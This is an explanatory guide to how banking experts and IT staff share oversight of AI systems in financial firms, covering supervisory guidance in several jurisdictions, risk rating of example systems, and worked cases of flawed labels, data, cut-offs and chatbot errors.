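# How banking experts and IT teams can oversee AI together in financial firms

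## Where financial firms use AI and who answers for it

Financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) in most parts of their business. Banks use it to score loan applications, screen payments for fraud, forecast how much cash they will need and draft reports. Overseeing these systems takes both banking and technical knowledge. A banking expert, someone with working knowledge of a function such as lending or payments, can judge whether an output makes sense for the business. The IT team, made up of the firm's own engineers, data scientists and technology staff, has the knowledge to check that the system runs as its builders intended. Many systems come from a supplier, an outside company that provides a model or software containing one. The supplier's staff know things about the system that nobody inside the bank does.

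### Five functions and the AI in them

Lenders decide who may borrow, how much and at what price. They used statistical credit scores long before people talked about AI in banking. Both those scores and the machine-learning versions estimate the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay), but the machine-learning versions use more data.

Payments staff move money between accounts and fix transfers that go wrong. AI in payments mostly monitors transfers and flags those that do not fit the customer's usual pattern or look like duplicates.

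The treasury manages the bank's own money and has to hold enough cash to cover withdrawals and payments as they fall due, without leaving too much idle. Forecasting is therefore the natural use for AI. Using AI to manage the cash is more ambitious and still experimental. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, describe a test in which the Bank of Canada and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, used a general ChatGPT model as the cash manager in a simulated payment system. The researchers added sudden cash shortages and payments with competing priorities. In the simulation, the model's recommendations preserved cash while keeping delays short.

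Financial-crime teams look for fraud, money laundering and customers using false identities. Fernández and colleagues report that about 130 financial institutions in South Korea jointly train one model to detect voice phishing, in which a caller tricks someone into handing over money or passwords. The institutions use federated learning, which lets each one train the model on its own records without pooling the data.

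Regulatory reporting is the least visible of the five. Staff send supervisors regular returns on the bank's capital, cash and loans. The definitions behind each figure are detailed, and putting one type of loan in the wrong category can change a total. Staff can use generative AI to search the rules and draft the commentary that accompanies a return.

### A score, a document or a chain of actions

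For the person who has to check these systems, it is more useful to distinguish them by what they produce for review than by how they work.

Predictive AI turns data into a score, a class or a forecast. Its developers take past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that customers did or did not repay, and adjust the model's internal settings until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. It is nearly impossible to check a single score by itself. If a model gives a borrower a 3% probability of default, neither default nor repayment proves the score wrong, so reviewers can judge the scores only over many cases.

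Generative AI produces text, code or other content. Most firms that use it rely on a foundation model, a large model that a specialist company trains on a vast body of text and customers adapt to their own purposes. A reviewer can compare the resulting document with the file line by line, but this takes time, and an invented figure looks just like a real one. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 70% of financial firms named unreliable outputs and hallucinations (plausible but false statements) as a leading risk.

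An AI agent carries out a series of actions with little or no human approval of each step. Given a goal, it splits the work into smaller tasks, uses tools such as databases or other models, and adjusts its approach based on the results. The reviewer gets the outcome and a log that may be long. An outcome that looks sound can rest on a mistake made many steps earlier. Some actions, such as a payment or a message to a customer, may also be impossible to reverse by the time anyone reads the log. Agents are no longer rare in large banks. The Swiss bank UBS, for example, has given its employees more than 12,700 personal agents, according to *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026).

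### One loan application

Suppose a bakery owner applies to a bank for £60,000 to buy a second oven and uploads two years of accounts and six months of bank statements.

A supplier's software extracts the turnover, profit and existing debts from those documents. An engineer on the bank's IT team connected that software to the lending system and gets the alert when the connection fails. A scoring model, which one of the bank's data scientists fitted to several years of past loans, then uses the figures to estimate the bakery's probability of default over the next year at 3%. The head of small-business lending set the system's cut-offs and is its business owner, the manager who answers for its results. The system approves applicants below 2%, declines those above 8% and refers the rest to a loan officer. The bakery's file therefore goes to a loan officer, with a two-page credit summary that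 a generative model drafted.

Practitioners call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output, or can change it, before it takes effect. It covers only the referred cases. For an applicant who scores 1% or 9%, the model's score and the cut-off determine the outcome.

Other people shaped the decision without seeing the bakery's file. A validator tested the scoring model before the bank began using it. A compliance officer checked the process against lending and discrimination law, including the rules on what the bank must tell applicants it turns down. An internal auditor will later examine whether the validator and the compliance officer did their jobs properly.

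Banks commonly sort these roles into three lines. The first line is the business that takes the risk. In this example, it includes the business owner, the loan officer, and usually the data scientist and engineer who build and run the system for them. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, including the validator and the compliance officer, who check the business. The third is internal audit. The supplier is outside all three lines, although its software handled the bakery's documents before anyone at the bank did.

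The lines of defence are a convention, and the organisation chart does not guarantee a good check. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by three US banking agencies, does not use the phrase and ties the quality of a validation to the rigour of the review, regardless of organisational structure. The lines also do not always work together smoothly. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at industry meetings in late 2025 cited cautious second-line risk functions and traditional validation methods as reasons why AI projects move slowly. The delay may be justified if that caution catches real problems.

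### Model risk and validation

The validator looks for model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The Federal Reserve's guidance, which does not cover generative AI or agents, separates a model's inherent risk from its materiality, or importance. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions in it and the weaknesses of its data. Materiality depends on how much of the bank's business the output affects and what the bank uses it for. The bakery's scoring model might be simple and well understood but still highly material, because every small-business loan passes through it.

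People tend to forget that a model can be used wrongly. A model fitted to loans for ovens and delivery vans will also produce a score for a property developer. The score will look like any other, but it may have no basis in the data.

Validation is a critical check of whether a model works as intended, and of its limits. The Federal Reserve divides it into three kinds of work:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. If the past loans leave out businesses that quietly closed before they formally defaulted, the model will be too optimistic about bakeries.
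- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 small businesses a 3% probability of default, about 30 should default within the year. Chance alone would typically shift that count by about 5, so 33 defaults mean little. Sixty would mean that the model understates the risk, or that the economy has turned since the data scientist built it.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff keep checking whether the model still performs as products, customers and markets change.

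Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review of a model by people with the expertise to find a problem, the independence to report it and the standing to have it fixed. A junior validator who reports to the head of lending may have the expertise but not the independence or the standing.

Financial authorities, firms and suppliers disagree on who should answer when an AI system fails. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of authorities placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, their most common answer, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of suppliers. Firms and suppliers most often preferred to settle responsibility case by case. Under that approach, the bakery's lender would have to argue with the supplier after the loan had gone bad.

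### How far adoption has gone

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026: 203 financial technology companies ("fintechs"), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI suppliers and 130 central banks and other authorities. It sent out the online questionnaire through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn. The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the work. Participation was voluntary, and firms assessed themselves. The sample leans towards small institutions, as 37% of the financial firms had fewer than 50 employees, and firms keen on AI were probably more likely to reply. The percentages therefore best describe interested firms and may be a poor guide to the largest banks.

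Of the 352 financial firms surveyed, 81% were at least piloting AI, but only 14% of all firms and 6% of traditional institutions put themselves at the most advanced stage. Three-quarters were at least piloting classical machine learning, the survey's closest category to predictive AI. The share was 71% for generative AI and 52% for agents, though more than half of the firms with agents were still piloting them.

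In the survey categories closest to the five functions, AI is well established in lending and financial crime prevention and much rarer in treasury. The match is not exact, and not every firm answered every question.

| Function | Nearest category in the Cambridge survey | Firms piloting or using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Credit risk and underwriting | 183 |
| Payments | Payments monitoring | 155 |
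| Treasury | Treasury and asset-liability management | 76 |
| Financial crime | Fraud detection | 194 |
| Financial crime | Money-laundering and identity checks | 175 |
| Regulatory reporting | Regulatory compliance | 138 |

For a second survey, FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, questioned 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. The software companies SAS and Microsoft paid for it. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10% of the executives said that AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their banks. A quarter expected this within two years and 76% within five. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that all but one of the 300 banks used AI somewhere in credit and risk decisions, and 41% used agents. Yet only 18% had fully working governance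 processes for their AI models, and 92% had at least one model running outside formal governance.

Both sponsors sell AI to banks, and SAS also sells risk and compliance software, so they benefit from a finding that banks are rushing into AI without enough governance. The numbers may still be accurate, but this is a reason to check them against a survey whose sponsors have nothing to sell. The Bank of England published one in the same month, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator.

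The British figures show more limited autonomy. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). But the most common use was supporting human decisions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

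The two surveys can both be right. They covered different firms, and "autonomous decisions" could loosely include the bakery lender's automatic approvals below 2%, which need no agent. The 76% figure also reflects what executives expect, which may not happen. The surveys do show that AI already plays a part in credit decisions at nearly every bank FT Longitude questioned, and that agents acting without close human involvement remain rare in Britain.

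### Where the knowledge sits

If the supplier's software counted an £18,000 flood insurance payment to the bakery as turnover, a loan officer who has read hundreds of small-business accounts would wonder why a bakery with one oven suddenly sold so much more bread, while the engineer monitoring the same data would see a valid number in the right field.

Suppose instead that the supplier updates its software, and the field for existing debts starts arriving empty for some applicants. The scoring model treats an empty field as zero. An engineer looking at the data feed could spot this within minutes, but the loan officer sees only a score of 3%, which is ordinary for a bakery. The validator tested the model before the update and may never have made a loan. Few people in a bank could catch both errors, and only the supplier's staff know exactly what the update changed.

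## What supervisors expect, and which systems need expert review

The two errors in the bakery's file need different reviewers, and financial authorities mostly leave the bank to decide who should review each. None of the main texts names a system that a banking expert must review. The authorities ask for reviewers with enough knowledge and independence, and with the authority to get something changed. These expectations range in force from American guidance without penalties to a European law with large fines.

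### The United States: effective challenge without penalties

The revised American guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, came out on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that American banks had built their model-risk departments around.

The Federal Reserve and its two partner agencies kept the central idea of the older text, effective challenge, which requires reviewers with expertise, independence and standing. Suppose a bank hires a retired lending manager for a week to review a scoring model. The manager has expertise and independence, but lacks standing if the data scientists can ignore the resulting memo. The agencies also want the challenge to continue from development through monitoring, so one review before launch is not enough.

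Supervisors are fairly vague about what counts as expertise. Their guidance on validation mentions technical knowledge and modelling expertise, while business knowledge comes up mainly where they discuss how a bank builds and uses a model. They write that model users can supply business context, that business managers may question the assumptions, particularly when a result surprises them, and that developers may test a model with its future users. They suggest these steps but do not require them, so a bank could follow the guidance fairly closely even if nobody on its validation team had ever made a loan.

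The agencies say the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. They wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Each bank has to set controls for them under its own risk management. At an American lender with the same set-up as the bakery's bank, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the generative model that drafts the credit summary, although the loan officer relies on both for the same application.

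### Singapore: all AI, in two steps

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects firms to make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and manage the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk.

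Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the first date applies to oversight and risk management systems and the second to life cycle controls and capability.

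The order matters for anyone who has to find reviewers. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's account of the draft MAS put out for consultation in November 2025, shows how the draft grouped the duties. Risk management included listing the firm's AI systems and rating their importance. Life cycle controls included human oversight, and MAS wanted the people who monitor AI to have both the capability and the authority to do it. The capability section covered the competence of staff who develop or deploy AI. If the final guidelines keep this grouping, as the tracker's headings suggest, a bank has to know by October 2027 which of its systems matter most, and then has one more year to put qualified people on them. A bank that starts recruiting only when the ratings are finished may not have enough time.

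The guidelines are not binding, but Hogan Lovells expects MAS to look at AI governance in routine inspections. The firm sells advice on this, so it gains if banks are worried. Its prediction is still plausible, because a supervisor that has written down what it expects will probably ask about it.

Firms also have a handbook, which MAS published in March 2026 with a consortium of financial firms and other organisations. It breaks the draft's principles into 17 recommendations and suggests actions for each. The rules for agents are less settled. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

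### Australia: a letter with a warning

In April, APRA (2026), the Australian prudential regulator, wrote to every firm it supervises after examining a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. Most of these firms accepted that existing standards already covered AI, but few had put those standards into practice through working governance. APRA noticed a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology", which overlooks that a model's behaviour can change after launch.

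The letter lists minimum expectations. Firms should keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, and someone should own each system from design to decommissioning. People should be involved in high-risk decisions. Staff need training in what AI can and cannot do, and boards need to understand enough to challenge what managers tell them. APRA also wants risk and audit staff to have the technical skills to assess AI themselves.

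APRA does not define a high-risk decision, so a firm needs its own way of rating decisions before it can decide where to assign human reviewers. APRA's letter also does not mention knowledge of lending or payments among the skills that reviewers need, which is surprising because the regulator's examples include loan processing and fraud prevention.

The letter has more force than the American guidance, though it adds no new rules. APRA treats its existing prudential standards as applying to AI, and it threatens stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

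### The international draft

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June and open for comment until 22 July, offers 12 practices for firms to choose from. The Board says it does not intend them as an international standard.

Four of the practices concern the firm as a whole: direction from the board, clear responsibilities, a risk framework that includes AI, and the ability to learn and adapt. Six concern each use of AI: rating its importance and risk, selecting a suitable model, governing the data, explaining the outputs, testing performance and arranging human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers.

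The Board gives banking experts a clearer role than the American guidance does. It wants business users and subject experts to contribute when a firm selects a model, before the firm builds or buys anything. It also wants business owners to meet regularly with risk managers, technologists, lawyers and developers. Auditors and testers should be separate from the team that developed the system, and the staff who monitor it after launch should not have helped design it.

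The Board asks that the people overseeing AI have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The first two resemble the American conditions of expertise and standing, but the third is more unusual. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason to accept the AI's output, even with the formal authority to overrule it. The Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of the review instead.

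### The European Union: duties with fines

The EU's AI Act is the only law among these texts. Three of its articles, as passed in 2024, concern the people around an AI system.

- **Article 4** applies to AI of any risk level. Firms that provide or use AI have to take measures so that their staff know enough about it for the work they do.
- **Article 14** applies to whoever develops a high-risk system. The developer has to design it so that a person can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.
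- **Article 26** applies to whoever uses a high-risk system. The user has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model has both sets of duties. Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. The restriction to natural persons matters for small-business lending. If the bakery were in the EU and its owner traded under their own name, the scoring model would probably be high-risk. It might not be if the borrower were a limited company, even though the bank would use the same model and cut-offs.

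The EU AI Act doesn't define competence, just as the American guidance doesn't define expertise. But Articles 14 and 26 together give a stronger reason to involve a banking expert, because the person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. It is hard to see how someone could do that for a mortgage score without being familiar with ordinary mortgage applicants.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It also proposed replacing firms' duty under Article 4 with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage firms to train their staff. Banks should take the date and the wording of Article 4 from the Act as amended in 2026, because many compliance guides still reproduce the 2024 version.

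### How to rate a system

All these authorities accept that a bank cannot check everything equally closely. A large bank may have hundreds of models and thousands of small AI tools, but very few people who understand both mortgages and machine learning. The bank needs a way to decide where those people should spend their time.

The American agencies use three criteria: a model's exposure, its purpose and its inherent risk. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's materiality. A bank can often measure exposure by the size of the portfolio. A model generally ranks higher on purpose if it helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk.

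The Singapore draft, as Hogan Lovells describes it, also had three factors. Impact is the harm a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others. Complexity depends on the data, the technology and how the firm applies it. Reliance is how much autonomy the system has and how far people supervise the process around it.

The two lists overlap, since exposure and purpose together are close to impact, and inherent risk is close to complexity. They differ in two ways that can change a rating. First, the American agencies define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, while MAS counted harm to customers directly. Wrongly turning down a reliable borrower is therefore a small error under the American definition, because the bank loses only a little interest, but a large one under MAS's, because the borrower may lose a house. Second, the American list does not include reliance as a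 separate criterion. Reliance hardly matters for a traditional scorecard that a loan officer reads, but it may be the most important of the six criteria for an agent.

Neither authority provides a formula for combining the scores. The Financial Stability Board keeps materiality and risk separate because an agent with an unimportant task may have access to sensitive data or critical systems, and could do serious damage if it went outside its limits. A bank that averaged the two scores would rate that agent as medium and overlook its high risk.

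The rating shows how closely to check a system, but not who should check it. For example, a tool with access to every employee's email may be rated dangerous, but security engineers should examine it. A system needs review by a banking expert if a serious error could look normal to someone who does not know the business. Technical reviewers are likely to miss such an error, so the bank needs someone from lending, payments or treasury.

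### Three invented systems

Take a bank with three AI systems.

The first is a mortgage scorer, a predictive model that the bank's data scientists built. It handles applications that lead to 20,000 loans a year, averaging £200,000 each, or £4 billion in total. It approves or declines the clear cases automatically and refers the rest to an underwriter, a specialist who assesses loan applications.

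The second is a meeting summariser, a generative tool that listens to internal meetings and circulates notes to the people who attended.

The third is a payments agent. About 400 outgoing transfers a day fail because of a wrong account number or a missing detail. The agent reads each rejection, looks up the correct information, repairs the payment and sends it again.

| Criterion | Mortgage scorer | Meeting summariser | Payments agent |
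|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (US) | High: £4 billion of loans a year | Low | High: 400 payments a day |
| Purpose (US) | High: controls credit risk | Low: internal notes | High: moves customers' money |
| Inherent risk (US) | Medium: many inputs, few recession years in the data | High: large, opaque model | High: long chains of actions |
| Impact (Singapore) | High: people may lose a home | Low | High: money may reach the wrong account |
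| Complexity (Singapore) | Medium | High | High |
| Reliance (Singapore) | High for automatic decisions | Low: attendees can correct the notes | High: acts before anyone looks |

The American guidance formally covers only the mortgage scorer. A bank can still apply the same criteria to the other two systems, and rating all three on one scale makes them easier to compare.

**The mortgage scorer** needs a banking expert at several points. Before launch, a senior underwriter who did not help build it should review it together with the validator. The validator can test whether the scores are statistically sound, while the underwriter should check which applicants the past data leave out, whether the definition of default fits the way the bank treats customers in difficulty, and where the cut-offs are set. Small mistakes are expensive at this scale. If the model predicts a default rate of 1% and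 the true rate is 1.5%, a year's lending will produce 300 defaults instead of the expected 200.

The reviewers must be able to reject a system. The Financial Stability Board describes a bank that put off further deployment of a machine-learning model after it tested poorly and kept its existing non-AI model. When the business need is urgent, the American agencies allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete if it tells the relevant people about the limitations and sets suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

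After launch, underwriters decide the referred cases one by one. They and the validator should also go through the results together, perhaps every quarter, including a sample of the automatic decisions that no underwriter saw. They should repeat the full review when the data scientists retrain the model or when the bank wants to use it for something new, such as loans to landlords. In the EU, the bank would have to name the people in charge of oversight once the high-risk duties apply.

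**The meeting summariser** rates high on complexity and low on nearly everything else, and complexity alone is not a reason to have a banking expert review a system. Before launch, the IT team and the security staff should check who can read the notes, where the supplier stores the recordings and how long it keeps them. After that, the people who were in the meeting are the best reviewers because they know what was said, and if the notes are wrong, they only have to correct them.

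The rating of a tool that summarizes meetings can change without any change to the software. Suppose the credit committee starts to file the summaries as its official record. If the committee approves a loan on condition that the borrower provides a new valuation of the property, and the tool omits that condition, the staff who release the money have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Once the summaries become the official record, a credit officer who attended the meeting should approve each one before it goes on file. The Financial Stability Board recommends a new assessment when a firm extends a system to critical operations, and the American agencies expect a bank to watch for the conditions under which an immaterial model could become material. Somebody has to notice the new use, which is a good reason to give even minor tools an owner.

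**The payments agent** needs a payments expert and an engineer from the start, and they have to work together on the list of what the agent may do. The payments expert knows which repairs are routine and which are warning signs. A mismatch between name and account number may be a typing error or an attempt at fraud, so the agent should not resolve it by picking the most likely account. The engineer can make sure that the agent has no access beyond the permitted repairs, that it logs each step and that staff can stop it at once.

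The Board suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value, and limits on the agent's direct access to payment systems. A firm can set the threshold by calculating how long the checks would take. At three minutes each, checking all 400 repairs would take 20 hours a day, which would defeat the purpose of the agent. If only 20 of the payments exceed £10,000, checking those would take an hour.

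That leaves 380 smaller payments that nobody approves. At an average of £1,500, they come to £570,000 a day, and if the agent misreads one type of rejection, it may repeat the mistake in dozens of them. The bank therefore also needs a daily cap on the total the agent can send, and a payments expert who checks a sample every day in the first months. The expert and the engineer should review the whole arrangement whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, the agent gets a new tool or the payment network changes its rules. An annual review would be too slow, since all three could happen within a month.

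### Objections from firms

Firms object to cost and repetition, but few object to the principle of checking AI in proportion to its risk. Tan reports that the regulator, in its summary of the Singapore consultation, described "strong support" for the principle among respondents. ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, also opened its response by backing the aim of responsible adoption.

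Proportionality is the more serious problem for small firms. A lender with 40 employees may have only one person who understands credit risk. That person set the cut-offs, reviews the referred cases and is the obvious person to challenge the model. The lender does not have enough staff to fully separate those who build, use and check the model.

Large firms suffer more from duplicated governance. The payments agent could appear in the model inventory, the supplier register, the cyber-risk register and the payments department's own risk log, each with its own form and committee. APRA found that checks of this kind were often fragmented across fields such as cyber security, data, privacy and model risk. This finding gives the complaint about duplication some support, but APRA was concerned that fragmented checks may not give enough assurance, while firms, including those at the Bank of England's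 roundtables, are concerned that the checks slow projects down.

Regulators have made several concessions, the largest by the American agencies, which say they drew on industry feedback. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the timing depend on the model. The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and they generally let banks with less than $30 billion in assets make their own arrangements. Singapore lets firms phase in its guidelines over two years. Its draft already allowed firms to have only basic policies if AI is not an integral part of a business process.

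The Financial Stability Board lets firms avoid duplication by extending the inventories and risk frameworks they already have, and by assessing materiality and risk in a single process. It notes without criticism that some banks with little AI keep their inventory in a spreadsheet. The EU AI Act, as originally passed, treats a bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law as meeting the Article 26 duty to monitor a high-risk system.

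These concessions make sense, but they make the bank's own rating more important. The head of a business line who wants a system running by spring has an incentive to call it immaterial, because a low rating means a quicker review. The second line should therefore confirm each rating and check the low ones most closely. It can only do this for systems it knows about, and most banks in the FT Longitude survey had models outside formal governance.

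A small lender with little or no second line can bring in an outside reviewer. The American agencies accept this as long as the bank oversees the work and makes clear who is responsible for what. For the lender with 40 employees, a few days a year from an experienced underwriter at another firm may help more than a new committee, if the managing director reads the findings and is willing to switch the model off.

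## How banking knowledge exposes flaws that technical tests miss

Data scientists usually test a scoring model on held-out data, which are past cases they set aside before fitting the model. They compare its predictions for these cases with the recorded outcomes. A good result means that the model reproduces the bank's records, but the records may be wrong, or the bank may have chosen the wrong outcome to predict. Someone who knows the business, such as an experienced underwriter, can look for these flaws without repeating the tests, at each step from the choice of purpose to later changes in use.

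### Purpose

Before anyone collects data, a banking expert should ask what the bank will do with the output.

Suppose a bank's treasury needs to forecast daily withdrawals, and its data scientists compare two models over 250 working days. Model A is off by £2 million on 249 days, but on a tax deadline it underestimates withdrawals by £200 million. Model B is off by £4 million every day. The average error, a common measure of accuracy, is £2.8 million for A and £4 million for B, so A scores better.

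A treasurer would choose B. If the treasury keeps £50 million in spare cash for surprises, model A would have left it £150 million short on the tax deadline. The data scientists could have used a measure that squares each error before averaging, which penalises large misses and puts B well ahead. But to choose that measure, they would have needed to know that one huge miss is worse for a treasury than hundreds of small ones.

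### The outcome to predict

Developers need a database field that represents the outcome they want to predict. The banking expert asks how each case gets its label.

Suppose the bakery's bank fitted its scoring model to 100,000 past loans, averaging £50,000 each. The database marks a loan as defaulted if the borrower falls 90 days behind within a year of taking it out. But 20,000 of the borrowers had a payment holiday, an agreed break from payments during which the system stops counting days in arrears. A café owner who runs out of money in month five and gets a six-month holiday cannot miss a payment until month eleven and reaches 90 days of arrears around month fourteen, so the database records the loan as good.

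Counting everyone who became unable to repay within the year gives a different picture:

| Borrowers | Loans | Recorded defaults | True defaults | Recorded rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment holiday | 80,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 4% | 4% |
| Payment holiday | 20,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 2% | 10% |
| All | 100,000 | 3,600 | 5,200 | 3.6% | 5.2% |

If the bank loses 40% of a loan when the borrower defaults, an average default costs £20,000. The records omit 1,600 defaults, so they understate expected losses by £32 million, implying £72 million instead of the true £104 million.

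The borrowers behind those losses would have failed anyway, but the wrong labels will lead the bank to charge too little for its next loans and set aside too little against losses on them. It may also lend to the wrong people. In the records, borrowers with a payment holiday look half as risky as the others, when they are really two and a half times as risky. If holidays were common among cafés and bakeries, the model will tend to score those businesses too favourably.

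The held-out test cannot reveal the problem. If the data scientists set aside 20,000 loans at random, about 720 will be labelled as defaults, and a well-fitted model will predict about that many. The true number is about 1,040, but the data does not show this. A data scientist who split the results by payment holiday would see default rates of 2% for loans with a holiday and 4% for those without, and might conclude that payment holidays work.

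A collections manager, who deals with borrowers in arrears, would probably ask what happens to the arrears clock during a payment holiday. Checking a random sample of 200 holiday loans would take only 50 hours, at 15 minutes a file. The sample should contain about 20 true defaults, only four of them recorded. The data scientists can then follow each loan for longer and refit the model. The head of lending may never have heard of the arrears clock, so the bank has to ask someone who works with the accounts.

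Financial-crime models have a similar weakness. If developers label people using investigators' past reports, every money launderer the investigators missed is labelled "clean", and a model that misses the same people will do well in the test.

### The data

For each important field, an expert can ask who fills it in and on what day.

Some mortgage databases have a single field for the property's value. When the bank repossesses a house, a surveyor values it again, and the new, usually lower figure overwrites the old one. Low valuations will therefore predict default extremely well in a model fitted to these data. The held-out loans contain the same overwritten figures, so the test result will be excellent. For a live application, the bank has only the original valuation, so the model loses much of its accuracy. An underwriter could spot this flaw because they know that nobody has a repossession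 value on the day of the application.

Past loan data also covers only applicants the bank approved. Suppose underwriters used to lend to businesses less than a year old only if a relative of the owner guaranteed the loan, and they recorded the guarantee in a letter rather than the database. Few of those loans defaulted. A model fitted to them will treat a short history as harmless, and the bank may start lending to new businesses without any guarantee. The loans held out for testing were selected the same way, so testing the model on them won't reveal the problem. An underwriter from that time would remember the letters and could explain why so few of the loans defaulted.

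### The input variables

A lender can delete sex, race and religion from its data and still discriminate, because other variables may stand in for them. A banking expert should ask whom a variable is likely to hurt and whether it has anything to do with repayment.

For example, a personal-loan underwriter may know that a nine-month gap in an employment record often means maternity leave. A model that lowers the score for such a gap will penalise women more than men, even if most of these women returned to the same job and salary. Including the gap may still improve the model's accuracy in tests, because some other borrowers with gaps had lost their jobs and defaulted.

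Data scientists can compare approval rates between groups, which is better evidence than an underwriter's suspicion, but they need to know which group each applicant belongs to. American lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, so testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses. An expert can point out which variables most need such a test.

### The cut-offs

The bakery's bank declines applicants whose probability of default is above 8%. A lending manager could derive that figure from the bank's margins. Suppose a £50,000 loan earns £1,740 after costs if the borrower repays and loses £20,000 if the borrower defaults. If p is the probability of default, the bank breaks even when 20,000 × p = 1,740 × (1 − p), which gives p = 8%.

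Data scientists often judge a model by how well it ranks borrowers, measured by how often a borrower who defaulted had a worse score than one who repaid. This measure is unaffected by the cut-off or by an error that makes every score too low by the same proportion, but both affect the bank's profit. If the payment-holiday error were spread evenly over all borrowers, an applicant with a score of 8% would have a true default risk of about 11.6%, and the bank would lose an average of about £770 on each such loan.

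The manager should therefore ask what each kind of mistake costs, and whether those costs have changed since someone last set the cut-off. If competition pushes the profit on a good loan down to £1,000, the break-even point falls to 4.8%. The model is as accurate as before, but the bank can now expect to lose money on some borrowers who used to be profitable.

### Written outputs

Generative AI can state a wrong rule in good prose. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* One question, which contained a deliberate mistake, asked how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, although savers could pay only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. Which? found that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver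 to break the tax authority's rules.

These were public chatbots, and a bank's own system may have better access to current rules. Suppliers have also released several generations of models since then, and one planted mistake is not enough to estimate an error rate. The example is still useful because the chatbots built on a wrong rule that the user introduced, and customers and busy employees will introduce wrong rules too. A savings adviser would notice the incorrect £25,000 figure before reading any of the advice.

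Engineers often test generated text by comparing it with an approved answer or by checking that it cites a source. An answer about dividing savings between cash and shares can closely match the approved one but use the wrong limit. Checking for a citation is not much more reliable. In the same investigation, Copilot listed Which? as a source for an answer about travel but did not follow its advice.

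Banking experts can improve these tests by writing the questions. A savings adviser could put a wrong limit or a discontinued account into each of 50 questions, and the engineers could rerun them all after every update.

### Changes in use

A model can also go wrong because the bank changed something other than the model. MAS reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) that they used models built from decision trees to estimate, among other things, how quickly borrowers repay loans early. A bank's treasury needs this estimate because the bank has to reinvest the repaid money, perhaps at a lower rate.

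Suppose a bank has £1 billion of fixed-rate loans, and its model predicts that borrowers will repay £50 million (5%) early this year. The bank then abolishes its early-repayment fee to attract customers, and borrowers repay £120 million (12%) early. If interest rates have fallen by two percentage points, the bank earns £1.4 million a year less when it lends out the unexpected £70 million again.

Engineers commonly monitor a model by checking whether its inputs still resemble the data they used to build it. This check can miss the effect of a fee change on repayments, because the borrowers' ages, incomes and loan sizes stay the same. Comparing the forecasts with actual repayments would reveal the problem, but only after some months. The product manager knows about the fee change on the day it is decided. Banks therefore need to ask their product managers regularly what has changed in prices,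 policy or target customers since the developers collected the data.

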